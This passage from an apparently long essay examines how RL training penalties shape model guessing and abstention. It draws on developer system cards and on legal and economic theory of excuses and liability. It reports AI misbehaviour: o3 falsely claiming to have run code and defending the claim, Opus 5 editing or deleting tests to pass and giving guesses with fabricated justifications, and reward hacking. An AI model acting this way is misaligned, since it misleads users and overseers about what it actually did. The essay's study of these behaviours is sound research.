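*When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) came closer to measuring abstention, by recording the share of outputs that a system selected and the error rate among them. With a standard noise correction, the system selected 86% of outputs when the check tended to accept wrong answers, and 10.3% of those selected were wrong. When the check tended to reject right answers, the system selected 83%, and 7.9% of those were wrong. Both differences are in the direction the algebra predicts. With the paper's own method, the error rates again differed in that direction (7.4% and 6.5%), but the shares selected did not (40% and 42%).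 The method applies its own selection rule, so these figures are weak evidence of what a model would learn to decline by itself.

A proper test would train one model with random marking errors and another with fixed wrong keys, under both the error-penalised reward and the Brier score. It would also need a corrected key for the final evaluation. Almost a third of the 498 questions in BIRD's small test set had needed correction before Zhu and Kang used it. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence would have looked badly overconfident when measured against the original key.

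## What have developers seen in their own models?

Researchers working with small models can vary a penalty and record what changes. Developers of leading models usually publish only what they observed, in reports called system cards released with each model. They rarely disclose the rewards they used in training, so the cause of a behaviour can be uncertain even when the card describes it well.

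### A wrong answer that the model kept writing

The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reproduces reasoning that the model wrote during training about the area of a triangle. The correct area is 24 cm², but the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48 because the answer key was wrong.

Anthropic often found answer thrashing on problems whose labels were wrong. In one example, the model works out that the area is 24 but then writes 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", objects in capital letters and suggests that a demon has possessed it. Its final response derives 24 in one line and gives the area as 48 in the next.

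Anthropic also used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph linked the written "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem statement, before it had calculated anything. The researchers then used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. For one token of the problem statement, its description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

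The evidence comes close to showing that the wrong label caused the model's behaviour on this problem. Anthropic knew which answer training had rewarded, and the internal evidence indicates that the model had memorised it. Confirming this would take a second training run with the label corrected. The effect also seems to have been narrow, since the model could still calculate 24 and Anthropic saw no distressed reasoning of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

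Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revised the explanation. That model also thrashed over variable names in code, for example, where it kept writing a different name from the one it intended. Wrong answer labels do not readily explain those cases, so Anthropic now suggests that the broader cause is memorised sequences. A wrong label can make a model memorise a sequence, but thrashing alone doesn't prove that a label was wrong.

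Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's, which would put the earlier model's rate near 0.03%. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the intended response. Occasionally it returned an empty list or something similar instead, so a memorised error can also end in a kind of abstention.

Both models showed internal activity associated with negative emotions while thrashing. Anthropic averaged 40 examples from Mythos Preview and found that representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose at the first wrong word and fell when the model recovered. Such signals can also occur without wrong labels. In Opus 4.6, a feature related to frustration was also active while the model struggled with a difficult integral and every approach reduced to I = I.

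Long indecision can look similar, although the model has no settled answer to contradict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem for which the model found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5, and changed its mind 30 times before settling on one. If the answer key accepted only one, a model that chose the other would lose the reward because of an ambiguity it could not resolve. But Anthropic does not report which answers the key accepted, so an unavoidable penalty is only a possible cause. The share of episodes with at least ten such reversals never exceeded 4% during Opus 5's training, but it passed 10% early in the training of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

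### Actions that o3 never took

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model often claimed to have run Python code although it had no tool for doing so, and it defended the claim when challenged. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it had not finished, and made up past experiences.

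Transluce suggested that rewards based only on outcomes might be partly responsible, because a model gets no reward for admitting that it can't solve a problem. Transluce was testing a model OpenAI had already trained and could not vary the reward, so the unavoidable penalty remains a suspected cause.

Transluce also offered explanations that do not involve such a penalty. Pretending to run code may have improved accuracy on some training tasks, as it seems to have done for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's reasoning models lose access to their private reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asks o3 how it reached an answer, the model may have no record to consult, in which case any specific account it gives is a guess.

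OpenAI's tests of o3 show a general increase in guessing. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the results for PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that both rates are shares of all questions. If so, o3 made definite claims on 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1 did, and false claims account for 17 of those points. Under a binary reward, o3 scores higher than o1 (59 points per hundred questions versus 47), but it scores lower if each error subtracts a point (26 versus 31). OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that the cause needed more research.

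The incentive to guess cannot fully explain the difference between o1 and o3, because OpenAI trains all its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their reasoning. Something else must have differed, such as the amount of this training, the tasks or the tools.

*OpenAI's o3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, attributes the model's odd behaviour to over-optimisation, which happens when a training algorithm is powerful enough to find flaws in the reward or the training environment. The article gives the example of a simulated cheetah that was meant to learn to run but instead cartwheeled forward at high speed. On this account, o3 fabricated because training had wrongly rewarded some false claims, which could happen even if every training task could be completed.

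Some of o3's false claims are hard to explain as attempts to earn any reward. It told one user that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. This claim makes the model look worse than the truth would. It may be what a person would write after such a task, in which case it comes from pretraining.

### Rewarding a model for admitting defeat

OpenAI changed the reward directly for its next reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. It set tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks required a missing network connection or missing hardware, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes. It also removed essential content from users' requests, such as the image a question was about.

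OpenAI then compared the new model with o3. The missing-image test used questions about scientific charts, with every chart removed. The table also includes the two models' wrong answers on SimpleQA, which OpenAI reports separately.

| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
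| Coding with an obstacle | deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | abstained when it should have | 44% | 53% |
| SimpleQA, without web access | wrong answers | 46% | 40% |

The model improved most on the first three tests, which closely resemble the tasks OpenAI trained it on. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, the model still failed to abstain almost half the time. On SimpleQA, where nothing in the question signals that the model will be unable to answer it, gpt-5-thinking abstained on only about 5% of questions. This suggests that the model learned to report particular kinds of obstacle more than to recognise the limits of its own knowledge.

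The improvement partly carried over to ordinary use. OpenAI used an automated monitor to check the models' private reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On labelled examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct. The newer model did worse in one category. It more often left out citations that its instructions required, but in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

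These results make it plausible that rewarding admissions reduces fabrication. They don't isolate the effect, because gpt-5-thinking differed from o3 in other ways and OpenAI published no version trained without the impossible tasks. The evidence from smaller models is better controlled, because Song and colleagues trained the same models with and without unanswerable problems.

A successful remedy also doesn't prove that penalties for honest admissions caused the problem. OpenAI gives a different explanation, that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick "fallible graders" because they earn a high, undeserved reward when they succeed.

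Both explanations can apply at once. If a perfect check gives 0 to every response to an impossible task, a model trained with an algorithm such as GRPO learns nothing from that task. But if the check accepts one false claim of success in 50, a false claim earns 0.02 points on average and an honest admission earns none, so training favours the false claim. A habit of always answering, learned on possible tasks, can also carry over to impossible ones. Giving a point for an honest admission reverses the incentive to make false claims and counteracts the habit.

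### An unprovable inequality and a silent tool

Mythos Preview's attempts at two impossible tasks ended differently. The first task was to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved as stated. The model quickly recognised that the problem was underspecified but tried to prove the inequality anyway. After several failures, it switched to a trivial special case, with the free variables set to zero, and reworked that approach 56 times. It then confidently presented an incorrect proof.

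In the second, the model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, including some that tried to extract the output through filenames, network ports and DNS requests. In a code comment, it wrote "This is getting desperate". It then drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

Anthropic tracked emotion vectors, which are patterns of internal activity associated with particular emotion words. The "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts at the proof and dropped when the model settled on the special case. In other transcripts, similar activity came before reward hacking, where the model exploited a flaw in how a task was scored. Anthropic suggests that representations of negative emotion may contribute to such behaviour. Its trainers have sometimes used these signals to find badly framed tasks.

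An unavoidable penalty is only a possible cause in both cases. Anthropic does not connect the false proof to earlier penalties for admitting defeat. The model's persistence could equally come from rewards on hard but solvable tasks, where another attempt often succeeds. If past penalties had taught it never to admit failure, the apology would be hard to explain.

Models also sometimes tamper with tests they can't pass. Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training found instances of the model editing or deleting tests to pass. Connecting this behavior with penalties for failing impossible tests would require a separate experiment.

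### Guesses presented as results

For that review, Claude models summarised roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest concerning pattern was a confident final answer that the model's private reasoning did not support. In one episode, the model faced a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a marked sheet into a cube. In its reasoning, it wrote that it lacked a clear view of the sheet and that B is the typical answer to such puzzles. It then gave the user a guess with a fabricated justification, claiming that only one option keeps the diagonals consistent along the shared edges when it had not done that analysis.

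Anthropic found a related case while monitoring internal use of Opus 5. The model was answering a multiple-choice question about a company's working capital and calculated $3,300, which was not one of the options. It tried to guess the answer key, chose $3,600 and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch. If its calculation was right, the question had no correct option. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

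A reward for the final letter alone would encourage the behavior in both cases, since a model loses no reward for inventing an explanation that isn't graded. But Anthropic does not trace the pattern to its rewards, and a model could also learn to write confident explanations by imitating worked solutions, so the unavoidable penalty is again only a possible cause.

More rarely, Opus 5 gave an answer slightly different from the one it had reached. When estimating how likely some code was to compile, it repeatedly settled on 0.85, then answered 0.82. This resembles thrashing, except that the model showed no sign of noticing. Most of these cases involved estimating numbers or reading them from figures, and Anthropic offers no explanation.

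Anthropic also tested whether Opus 5 would consult the documentation for an unfamiliar command-line tool before running a command that could change the system. It did better than every earlier Claude model and came close to the maximum score, so a model that bluffs on puzzles may still check when it can. However, people who tried Opus 5 before release complained that it made unsupported claims, often followed by theatrical retractions.

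Opus 5 also guessed more than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on factual questions. Anthropic gave it the public questions from AA-Omniscience, a test that models must answer without looking anything up. Its accuracy was 11% higher, and its rate of false answers was 6% higher. If those are percentage points, Opus 5 gave 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile at λ = 1 but not at λ = 3.

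### How often do leading models guess?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test in November 2025. The firm, which compares AI models, found that all but three of those it tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. It also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it does not give the right answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

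Artificial Analysis published new figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" in the table is a setting that controls how long a model reasons. The figure for medium effort comes from the test's results page, where the firm lists it as one of the two lowest.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Guessing rate |
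|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

The two rows for Gemini 4 Carbon show that the setting alone changed its rate from 4% to 11%, so the rates alone don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic penalise abstaining more than Google does. Wording also matters. Moon found that abstention rose sharply when one line about how to reply was added.

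The guessing rate also depends on what a model knows, because each model is scored only on the questions it did not answer correctly. Suppose two models both answer only when their chance of being right is above 50%. The first is certain of 60% of the answers and has no idea about the rest, so it abstains on the rest and its guessing rate is 0%. The second is certain of 20%, has a 60% chance of being right on another 40%, and has no idea about the remaining 40%. It gets 44% right and 16% wrong, and abstains on 40%, so its guessing rate is 16/56, or 29%.

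A model can also have a low rate while knowing very little. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%. A model with a high rate can still give few false answers if it is accurate enough. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the current questions, gets 79% of them right. If it guessed wrong on half of the rest, about 10% of all its answers would be false.

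Guessing rates can differ widely even between models from the same release. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's figures imply rates of 89% for gpt-5-thinking and 33% for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two models also differ in factual knowledge, and OpenAI does not say whether it rewarded abstaining differently when training them.

A developer may also train a model not to guess while other rewards encourage guessing. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly in environments that test whether the model is honest when it doesn't know an answer. As training went on, features related to uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in those environments. How often a released model guesses depends on the balance of all these influences.

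That balance can change quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88% on the test's original questions in late 2025. A year later, after Artificial Analysis had revised the test to remove questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. The revision alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Google could have rewarded abstention, changed the fine-tuning targets for unfamiliar questions, or filtered answers with a separate estimate of confidence, but the guessing rate doesn't show which.

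## Do the reasons for excusing people apply to training a model?

Most people would object to fining a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a parked car. The fine would be unfair because the driver did nothing wrong, and useless because no fine could have made the driver stop in time. Both objections might apply to penalising a model for not knowing a stranger's birthday. The objection about fairness matters only if a model can be wronged, which is disputed. Experiments can test whether the penalty is useless.

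### What Bentham would excuse

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's only reason for excusing people was that punishing them would be useless. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he starts from the premise that all punishment is an evil, justified only if it prevents a greater one. He therefore exempts people whom the threat of punishment could not have influenced, including young children, the insane, people who don't realise what they are doing, and anyone who acts before the law exists or has no chance to learn of it. Bentham thought the usual explanation, that such people have no vicious will, was relevant only as another way of saying that the threat could not work.

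Uselessness is one of four grounds on which he rules out punishment, and all four have rough counterparts in training.

| Ground | Why punishment is wrong | Closest case in training |
|---|---|---|
| Groundless | The act did no harm | A faulty key rejects a right answer |
| Useless | The threat could not prevent the act | The check deducts a point from every possible response, so the deduction cancels |
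| Unprofitable | Punishment does more harm than it prevents | Penalties on hard questions make the model refuse easy ones |
| Needless | Instruction would work as well | Target answers of "I don't know" would teach the model to abstain |

A penalty for inventing a stranger's birthday is not groundless, because the date is almost certainly false. It also has a use, since it can teach the model to stop giving wrong dates even though it cannot teach it the right one. Bentham's argument is therefore a reason to excuse the model for not knowing the date, but not for guessing. The penalty could still be unprofitable or needless, depending on its side effects and the alternatives.

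### Hart's reply and shared parameters

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, later collected in *Punishment and Responsibility*, found a gap in Bentham's reasoning. Even if a threat is useless against a particular person, punishing that person may still deter others. Some people commit crimes hoping to pass them off as accidents or blackouts, and such pleas sometimes succeed because they are hard to disprove. Some of those people would obey the law if it accepted no excuses. The objection is stronger because Bentham himself wrote in his notes that setting an example is the most important purpose of punishment.

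Hart also discusses a partial answer from Glanville Williams, a scholar of criminal law. Williams argued that exempting the mentally ill does not weaken the threat of punishment for everyone else, because scientific tests can tell them apart and a sane criminal cannot choose to become one of them. If he is right, an excuse does little to weaken deterrence when it covers a clearly defined group that nobody can pretend to belong to.

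Something like Hart's effect on others occurs inside a model, because the same parameters produce its answers to different questions, so a penalty on one answer can change the rest. For example, when Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on unanswerable mathematics questions, it also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions. A penalty for inventing strangers' birthdays could therefore reduce fabrication about other subjects.

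The effect can also be harmful, as when penalties on unanswerable questions led a model to stop answering ones it could easily get right. People who hear about a fine usually also hear what it was for, so they can judge whether their own situation is similar. A gradient update includes no such explanation. Its effect on answers to other questions depends on how the model represents those questions, and the model may represent two questions similarly even though it can answer only one correctly. Hart's point shows that penalising a blameless error may be useful, but not that the benefit exceeds the harm.

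A model in training can also benefit from a false excuse, even without intending to deceive anyone. KARL rewards abstaining when no response in the group is right. As a model abstains more often, more groups meet that condition, even on questions the model could have answered, so the reward becomes easier to earn.

### Where the law excuses and where it does not

In practice, the law often punishes people who could not reasonably have known they were breaking it. Under *strict liability*, a person can be guilty despite having taken proper care. Hart's example is a law against selling adulterated milk, which applies even to a seller who did not know the milk was adulterated. Most such offences are minor and carry a fine.

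The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lambert v. California* (1957) is a rare exception. Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Lambert had lived there for over seven years and had been convicted of forgery, but she had not registered. The trial court refused to hear proof that she didn't know about the requirement, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

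The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Lambert's conduct was "wholly passive", and nothing about living in a city would prompt a person to ask whether she had to register. When she learned of the duty, she had no chance to comply before facing the penalty. The majority held that a conviction required proof that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty. It left in place the general rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, saw no difference in fairness between Lambert and an equally innocent person imprisoned for a drug offence. He predicted that the decision would prove "an isolated deviation from the strong current of precedents".

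The reasoning in *Lambert* supports excusing a correct answer that a faulty key marks wrong far more than it supports excusing an invented birthday. Lambert won because she had no warning. A model asked for a stranger's birthday may have a usable sign that it doesn't know, since Kang and colleagues' models learned to abstain selectively on unfamiliar questions. But when a model solves a problem about a triangle with an area of 24, nothing in the problem warns it that the answer key lists 48.

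The defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), a U.S. Supreme Court case, did have a warning. Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about insanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year, inspectors found evidence of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the trial court fined him $50 for each.

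The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The prosecution had to show only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, not that he knew about the rodents. But the law "does not require that which is objectively impossible". A defendant who claims to have been powerless must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant could have prevented or corrected the violation.

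The binary reward has no equivalent procedure, because a report that a task is impossible scores 0 even if it is true. Under a rule closer to *Park*, the model would have to name the obstacle, such as a missing file, and trainers would treat the report as a failure only if they could show that the task was possible. Requiring a specific obstacle would make it harder for the model to get the reward with a vague claim of impossibility. OpenAI already knew the obstacles in gpt-5-thinking's impossible tasks, because it had created them.

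Powerlessness is also a limited defence. It might excuse a company president for rodents in a warehouse, but not for falsely reporting that the warehouse was clean. Likewise, a missing tool excuses a model for not running a program, but not for inventing the program's output.

### Why taking care is not enough

Economists usually set fairness aside and ask how a rule changes behaviour. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares two rules for accidents. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay for the harm they cause only if they were careless, while under strict liability they pay however carefully they drove. Both rules give drivers a reason to take care, but only strict liability gives them a reason to drive less.

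Suppose driving carefully costs a driver $2 per trip in lost time and still causes an expected $8 of harm to pedestrians. Careless driving costs no time but raises the expected harm to $15. Care is therefore worthwhile, since it lowers the total cost of a trip to society from $15 to $10. The table shows which trips the driver will make.

| Trip in a week | Worth to the driver | Negligence rule | Strict liability |
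|---|---|---|---|
| First | $30 | goes | goes |
| Second | $14 | goes | goes |
| Third | $6 | goes | stays at home |
| Fourth | $1 | stays at home | stays at home |

Under the negligence rule, the driver takes care, owes nothing for accidents and goes on every trip that is worth more than $2 to them. The third trip is worth $6 to the driver but costs society $10, a net loss of $4. Under strict liability, the driver takes the full $10 into account and makes only two trips.

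Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general conditions. If x is the cost of taking the best level of care on each trip, p(x) the remaining chance of an accident and h the harm it would cause, the driver keeps adding trips until

negligence: value of one more trip = x
strict liability: value of one more trip = x + p(x)h

For a model, answering a question corresponds to making a trip, working carefully to driving carefully, and abstaining to staying at home. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will almost always be wrong, however carefully it works. If trainers excuse that error because care could not have prevented it, they are applying a negligence rule. A wrong date then scores 0 and a correct one still scores 1, so guessing becomes slightly better on average than abstaining. At λ = 1, if the model gets a question right only 30% of the time even when it works carefully,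 the excuse raises its average score for answering from −0.40 to +0.30. The excuse turns the error-penalised reward back into the binary reward on exactly the questions where the model should abstain.

Strict liability also requires less information than negligence. According to Shavell, a court applying strict liability needs to know only how much harm occurred. Under negligence, it must also find out how careful the person was and decide how careful they should have been. That standard will leave out habits the court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, so drivers have no legal reason to keep them up. Similarly, trainers who want to excuse unavoidable errors must determine whether the model could have got the answer right. To apply a plain penalty, they need only a reliable way to check the answer.

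Strict liability gives the right incentive only if the payment matches the harm. A driver who owed $80 in expected damages for $8 of expected harm would give up useful trips, and a model trained with too high a λ will give up useful answers. The rule matters most when the remaining risk is large. American courts generally apply negligence and reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as blasting. They usually require the activity to be uncommon as well. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues against that second requirement. Danger is a better guide than rarity for training too, because questions about obscure people may be common, but a model that answers them will usually be wrong.

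The result is more complicated because pedestrians can also prevent accidents. Drivers and pedestrians must each bear the whole loss from accidents to choose the right number of trips and walks. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can make both groups choose correctly, so lawmakers have to decide whose activity matters more.

In earlier work, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi offers a simpler principle. If either party could prevent an accident alone, the one who can do so more cheaply should. This principle fits wrong answer keys well, because trainers can correct the key and the model cannot. The model can avoid the penalty only by abstaining or learning the wrong answer.

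### When should luck affect the reward?

Shavell assumes that people don't mind risk. If they do, making them pay for bad luck has a drawback of its own. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies a worker whose employer cannot see their effort, only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on chance.

One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. If the repairman's pay were fixed, he would have no reason to work hard. Under the best contract in the example, he earns (x/2 + 1/4)² if the machine runs for a time x. The expected time is 1/2, for which he earns 1/4. If the machine breaks down immediately, he earns only 1/16, even if he worked hard and was unlucky. The employer knows this may happen but keeps the penalty because the result is the only evidence of effort.

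The contract can improve if the employer learns something more. Let a be the worker's effort, x the result and y an additional signal, such as a report on which part of the machine failed. Holmstrom proves that the signal is valuable unless the joint probability of x and y can be split into

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

When this equation holds, y gives no information about effort beyond what x gives. When it fails, a contract that uses y can make both sides better off, a result called the *informativeness principle*. The repairman should earn more if the report shows that a part outside his control failed than if one of his own parts had failed after the same time. Similarly, a farm worker should not be paid less because a natural disaster destroyed the crop.

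The principle excuses bad luck only when there is separate evidence of it. A corrected answer key is such evidence, because it shows that the earlier mark was weak evidence of how well the model had reasoned. But in Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment, no report identifies which results were flukes caused by laboratory noise, and the results are the only evidence about whether a 70% forecast was right. The principle also does not excuse a guess at a birthday, because the trainers can see whether the model answered or abstained, and so can observe the act they want to discourage.

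Holmstrom's reason for shielding workers from luck does not apply directly to training a model. He assumes that the worker dislikes risk, and notes that the problem can be avoided if the worker doesn't. Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward, so the model doesn't need to be compensated for risk. Luck still makes updates noisier, so trainers can gain by filtering it out. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes some of it. The theorem also assumes that the worker chooses a level of effort from a continuous range, which is a poor description of the choice between answering and abstaining.

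### Defensive doctors and cautious candidates

People who fear a penalty sometimes protect themselves in ways that help nobody else. Doctors may order extra tests to guard against lawsuits, a practice called defensive medicine. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. It found that state reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability, such as caps on damages, lowered medical spending by 5–9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

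Active-duty patients at American military hospitals could not sue for negligent care, but their dependents could. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* and found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

Malpractice law is mostly based on negligence, so these results do not show that strict liability makes people defensive. A doctor who took proper care should already have an excuse, but courts can misjudge what proper care was, so extra tests may still seem worth ordering. This suggests that an excuse is of limited help if the people applying it often make mistakes. The extra tests are also more like needless qualifications in an answer than like a refusal. A doctor who turns away risky patients would be closer to a model that abstains too much.

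Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers are a closer comparison. Older versions of the SAT had five options per question and deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, so a random guess scored 0 on average. A candidate who could rule out one option gained an average of 1/16 of a point by guessing among the rest, so skipping such a question was hedging.

Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, used practice questions from SAT history exams to test how a penalty for wrong answers affects guessing. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. When there was a small penalty and the test was presented as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew as much and were as confident. Attitudes to risk explained only part of this difference. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored lower. Chile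 later removed the penalty from its national university entrance exam, and Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, found that this reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions.

A penalty that is mathematically neutral towards blind guessing can still make people too cautious. Models can also become too cautious, but apparently for other reasons. A reward that is a simple average includes no risk aversion, and models in the training experiments abstained too often largely because penalties on hard questions also made them abstain on easy ones. Telling exam candidates that guessing is worthwhile may help them, but a model needs training that teaches it to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it cannot.

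### A threat comes before the act, an update after it

Exam candidates know the rules before they answer, and legal threats also work by being known in advance, but a training penalty is applied after the model answers. Bentham considers a law made after the act useless because it could not have influenced what the person did. A training penalty cannot influence the answer it penalizes either, but that does not make it useless, because it is meant to change later answers. The closest match in Bentham is what he calls reformation, in which punishment changes the offender's will. A training update can change a model even if the model does not understand the penalty or fear another one.

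The contrast is only partial, because a scoring rule in the prompt gives a model some warning. GPT-5-mini responded to such a rule without further training, but the models Moon tested mostly did not, so trainers cannot assume a model will act on the warning.

In one respect, mistaken penalties may be worse for a model than for a person. Someone who receives a parking fine meant for another car can dismiss it as an error and go on parking as before. A training update changes the model even when the penalty is mistaken, which is probably why Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 for the triangle's area. The case for removing bad labels rests on this effect and does not depend on what the model deserved.

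### Could a penalty be unfair to a model?

Hart defended excuses as a protection for the individual, not as a way to make threats efficient, and he accepted that they may weaken deterrence. In his view, the law should work as a "choosing system", in which people know the penalties for their actions and decide for themselves how to act. They can then predict when they will face punishment and plan their lives around it. If the law did not excuse accidents, he wrote, "a collision alone would land us in jail".

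This defence assumes someone with a life to plan. Hart contrasts law with other ways of controlling people, including hypnosis and conditioning, and training by gradient updates looks more like conditioning. The signs of negative emotion that Anthropic found inside its models do not settle whether a model can be wronged. Bentham's approach would not require an answer, because if a penalty caused a model to suffer, the suffering would count against the penalty whether or not it was fair.

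Even if models can be wronged, Hart's principle would not protect every unavoidable error. It protects those who had no real choice, and a model that can say "I don't know" without losing any reward has a choice. The binary reward removes that choice, so if any penalty in training is unfair in Hart's sense, it is the one for admitting ignorance.

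## How can trainers tell which errors were unavoidable, and what should they do with them?

Trainers have to recognise an unavoidable error before they can excuse or relabel it. Because they cannot look up what a model knows, they usually let it attempt a question several times and take repeated failure as a sign that it cannot answer correctly.

### What repeated failure proves

A model with a chance p of answering correctly will fail 16 independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^16. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper bound on p:

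(1 − p)^16 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17

A model that fails a question in all 16 attempts could still get it right about one time in six. This upper bound is 31% for 8 attempts, 1.2% for 256 and 0.3% for 1,000. The 170 failures behind each of Gekhman and colleagues' Unknown facts are therefore good evidence that the model could not have answered correctly, but one failed GRPO group is not.

Small samples are most misleading when few questions are hopeless. Suppose a model has no chance on 100 of 1,000 questions and a 10% chance on each of the others. After 16 attempts at every question, it will have no correct answers on about 267, including 167 that it can sometimes answer. Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, rewards abstaining when no response in a group is right, so it would reward abstaining on all 267.

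More attempts lower the bound, but a model can fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from stored facts that it fails to recall, and concludes that recall is the main bottleneck. A tight length limit can also make easy problems look hard, so *POPE* (2026), a study of training on hard problems, allowed attempts of up to 32,000 tokens.

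### Problems that become solvable later

An error can be unavoidable today and avoidable after more training, so trainers who excuse it may give up a skill the model could have learned. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and tracked the test problems it had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during ordinary training, but a larger number of problems went from solvable to failed in all 256 attempts. Luck explains some of these changes, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time.

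They then trained only on problems with no right answer in eight attempts, the ones a trainer might excuse. After this training, the model solved a larger share of problems on difficult benchmarks at least once in 256 attempts than it had before. Each wrong answer earned −1 regardless of the other attempts in its group, so training moved probability away from the wrong answers the model had given and towards all others. That should help mainly where a right answer already had some probability, which suggests that the model could have solved many of these problems.

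Chen and colleagues propose a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. With this method, the model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 16 before training and 14 after ordinary GRPO. Its single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was slightly lower than with GRPO, at 75.6% compared with 77.5%.

Models can learn some tasks that they never solve at first. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a graph-search task that it initially could not solve. Denser rewards, incentives for diverse answers and finer assignment of credit all failed, but adding easier examples eventually let the model solve the hard version. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model first trained on a family of programming problems with partial credit for each test passed. After a switch to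 all-or-nothing rewards, it fully solved fewer than 1% of them for about 450 steps, then suddenly found the key strategy. If a trainer had relabelled these problems as impossible, the model would not have found it.

All these gains were on reasoning problems. The case for teaching a model to give up is much stronger for arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, which it cannot learn through practice.

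### Matching the targets to what the model knows

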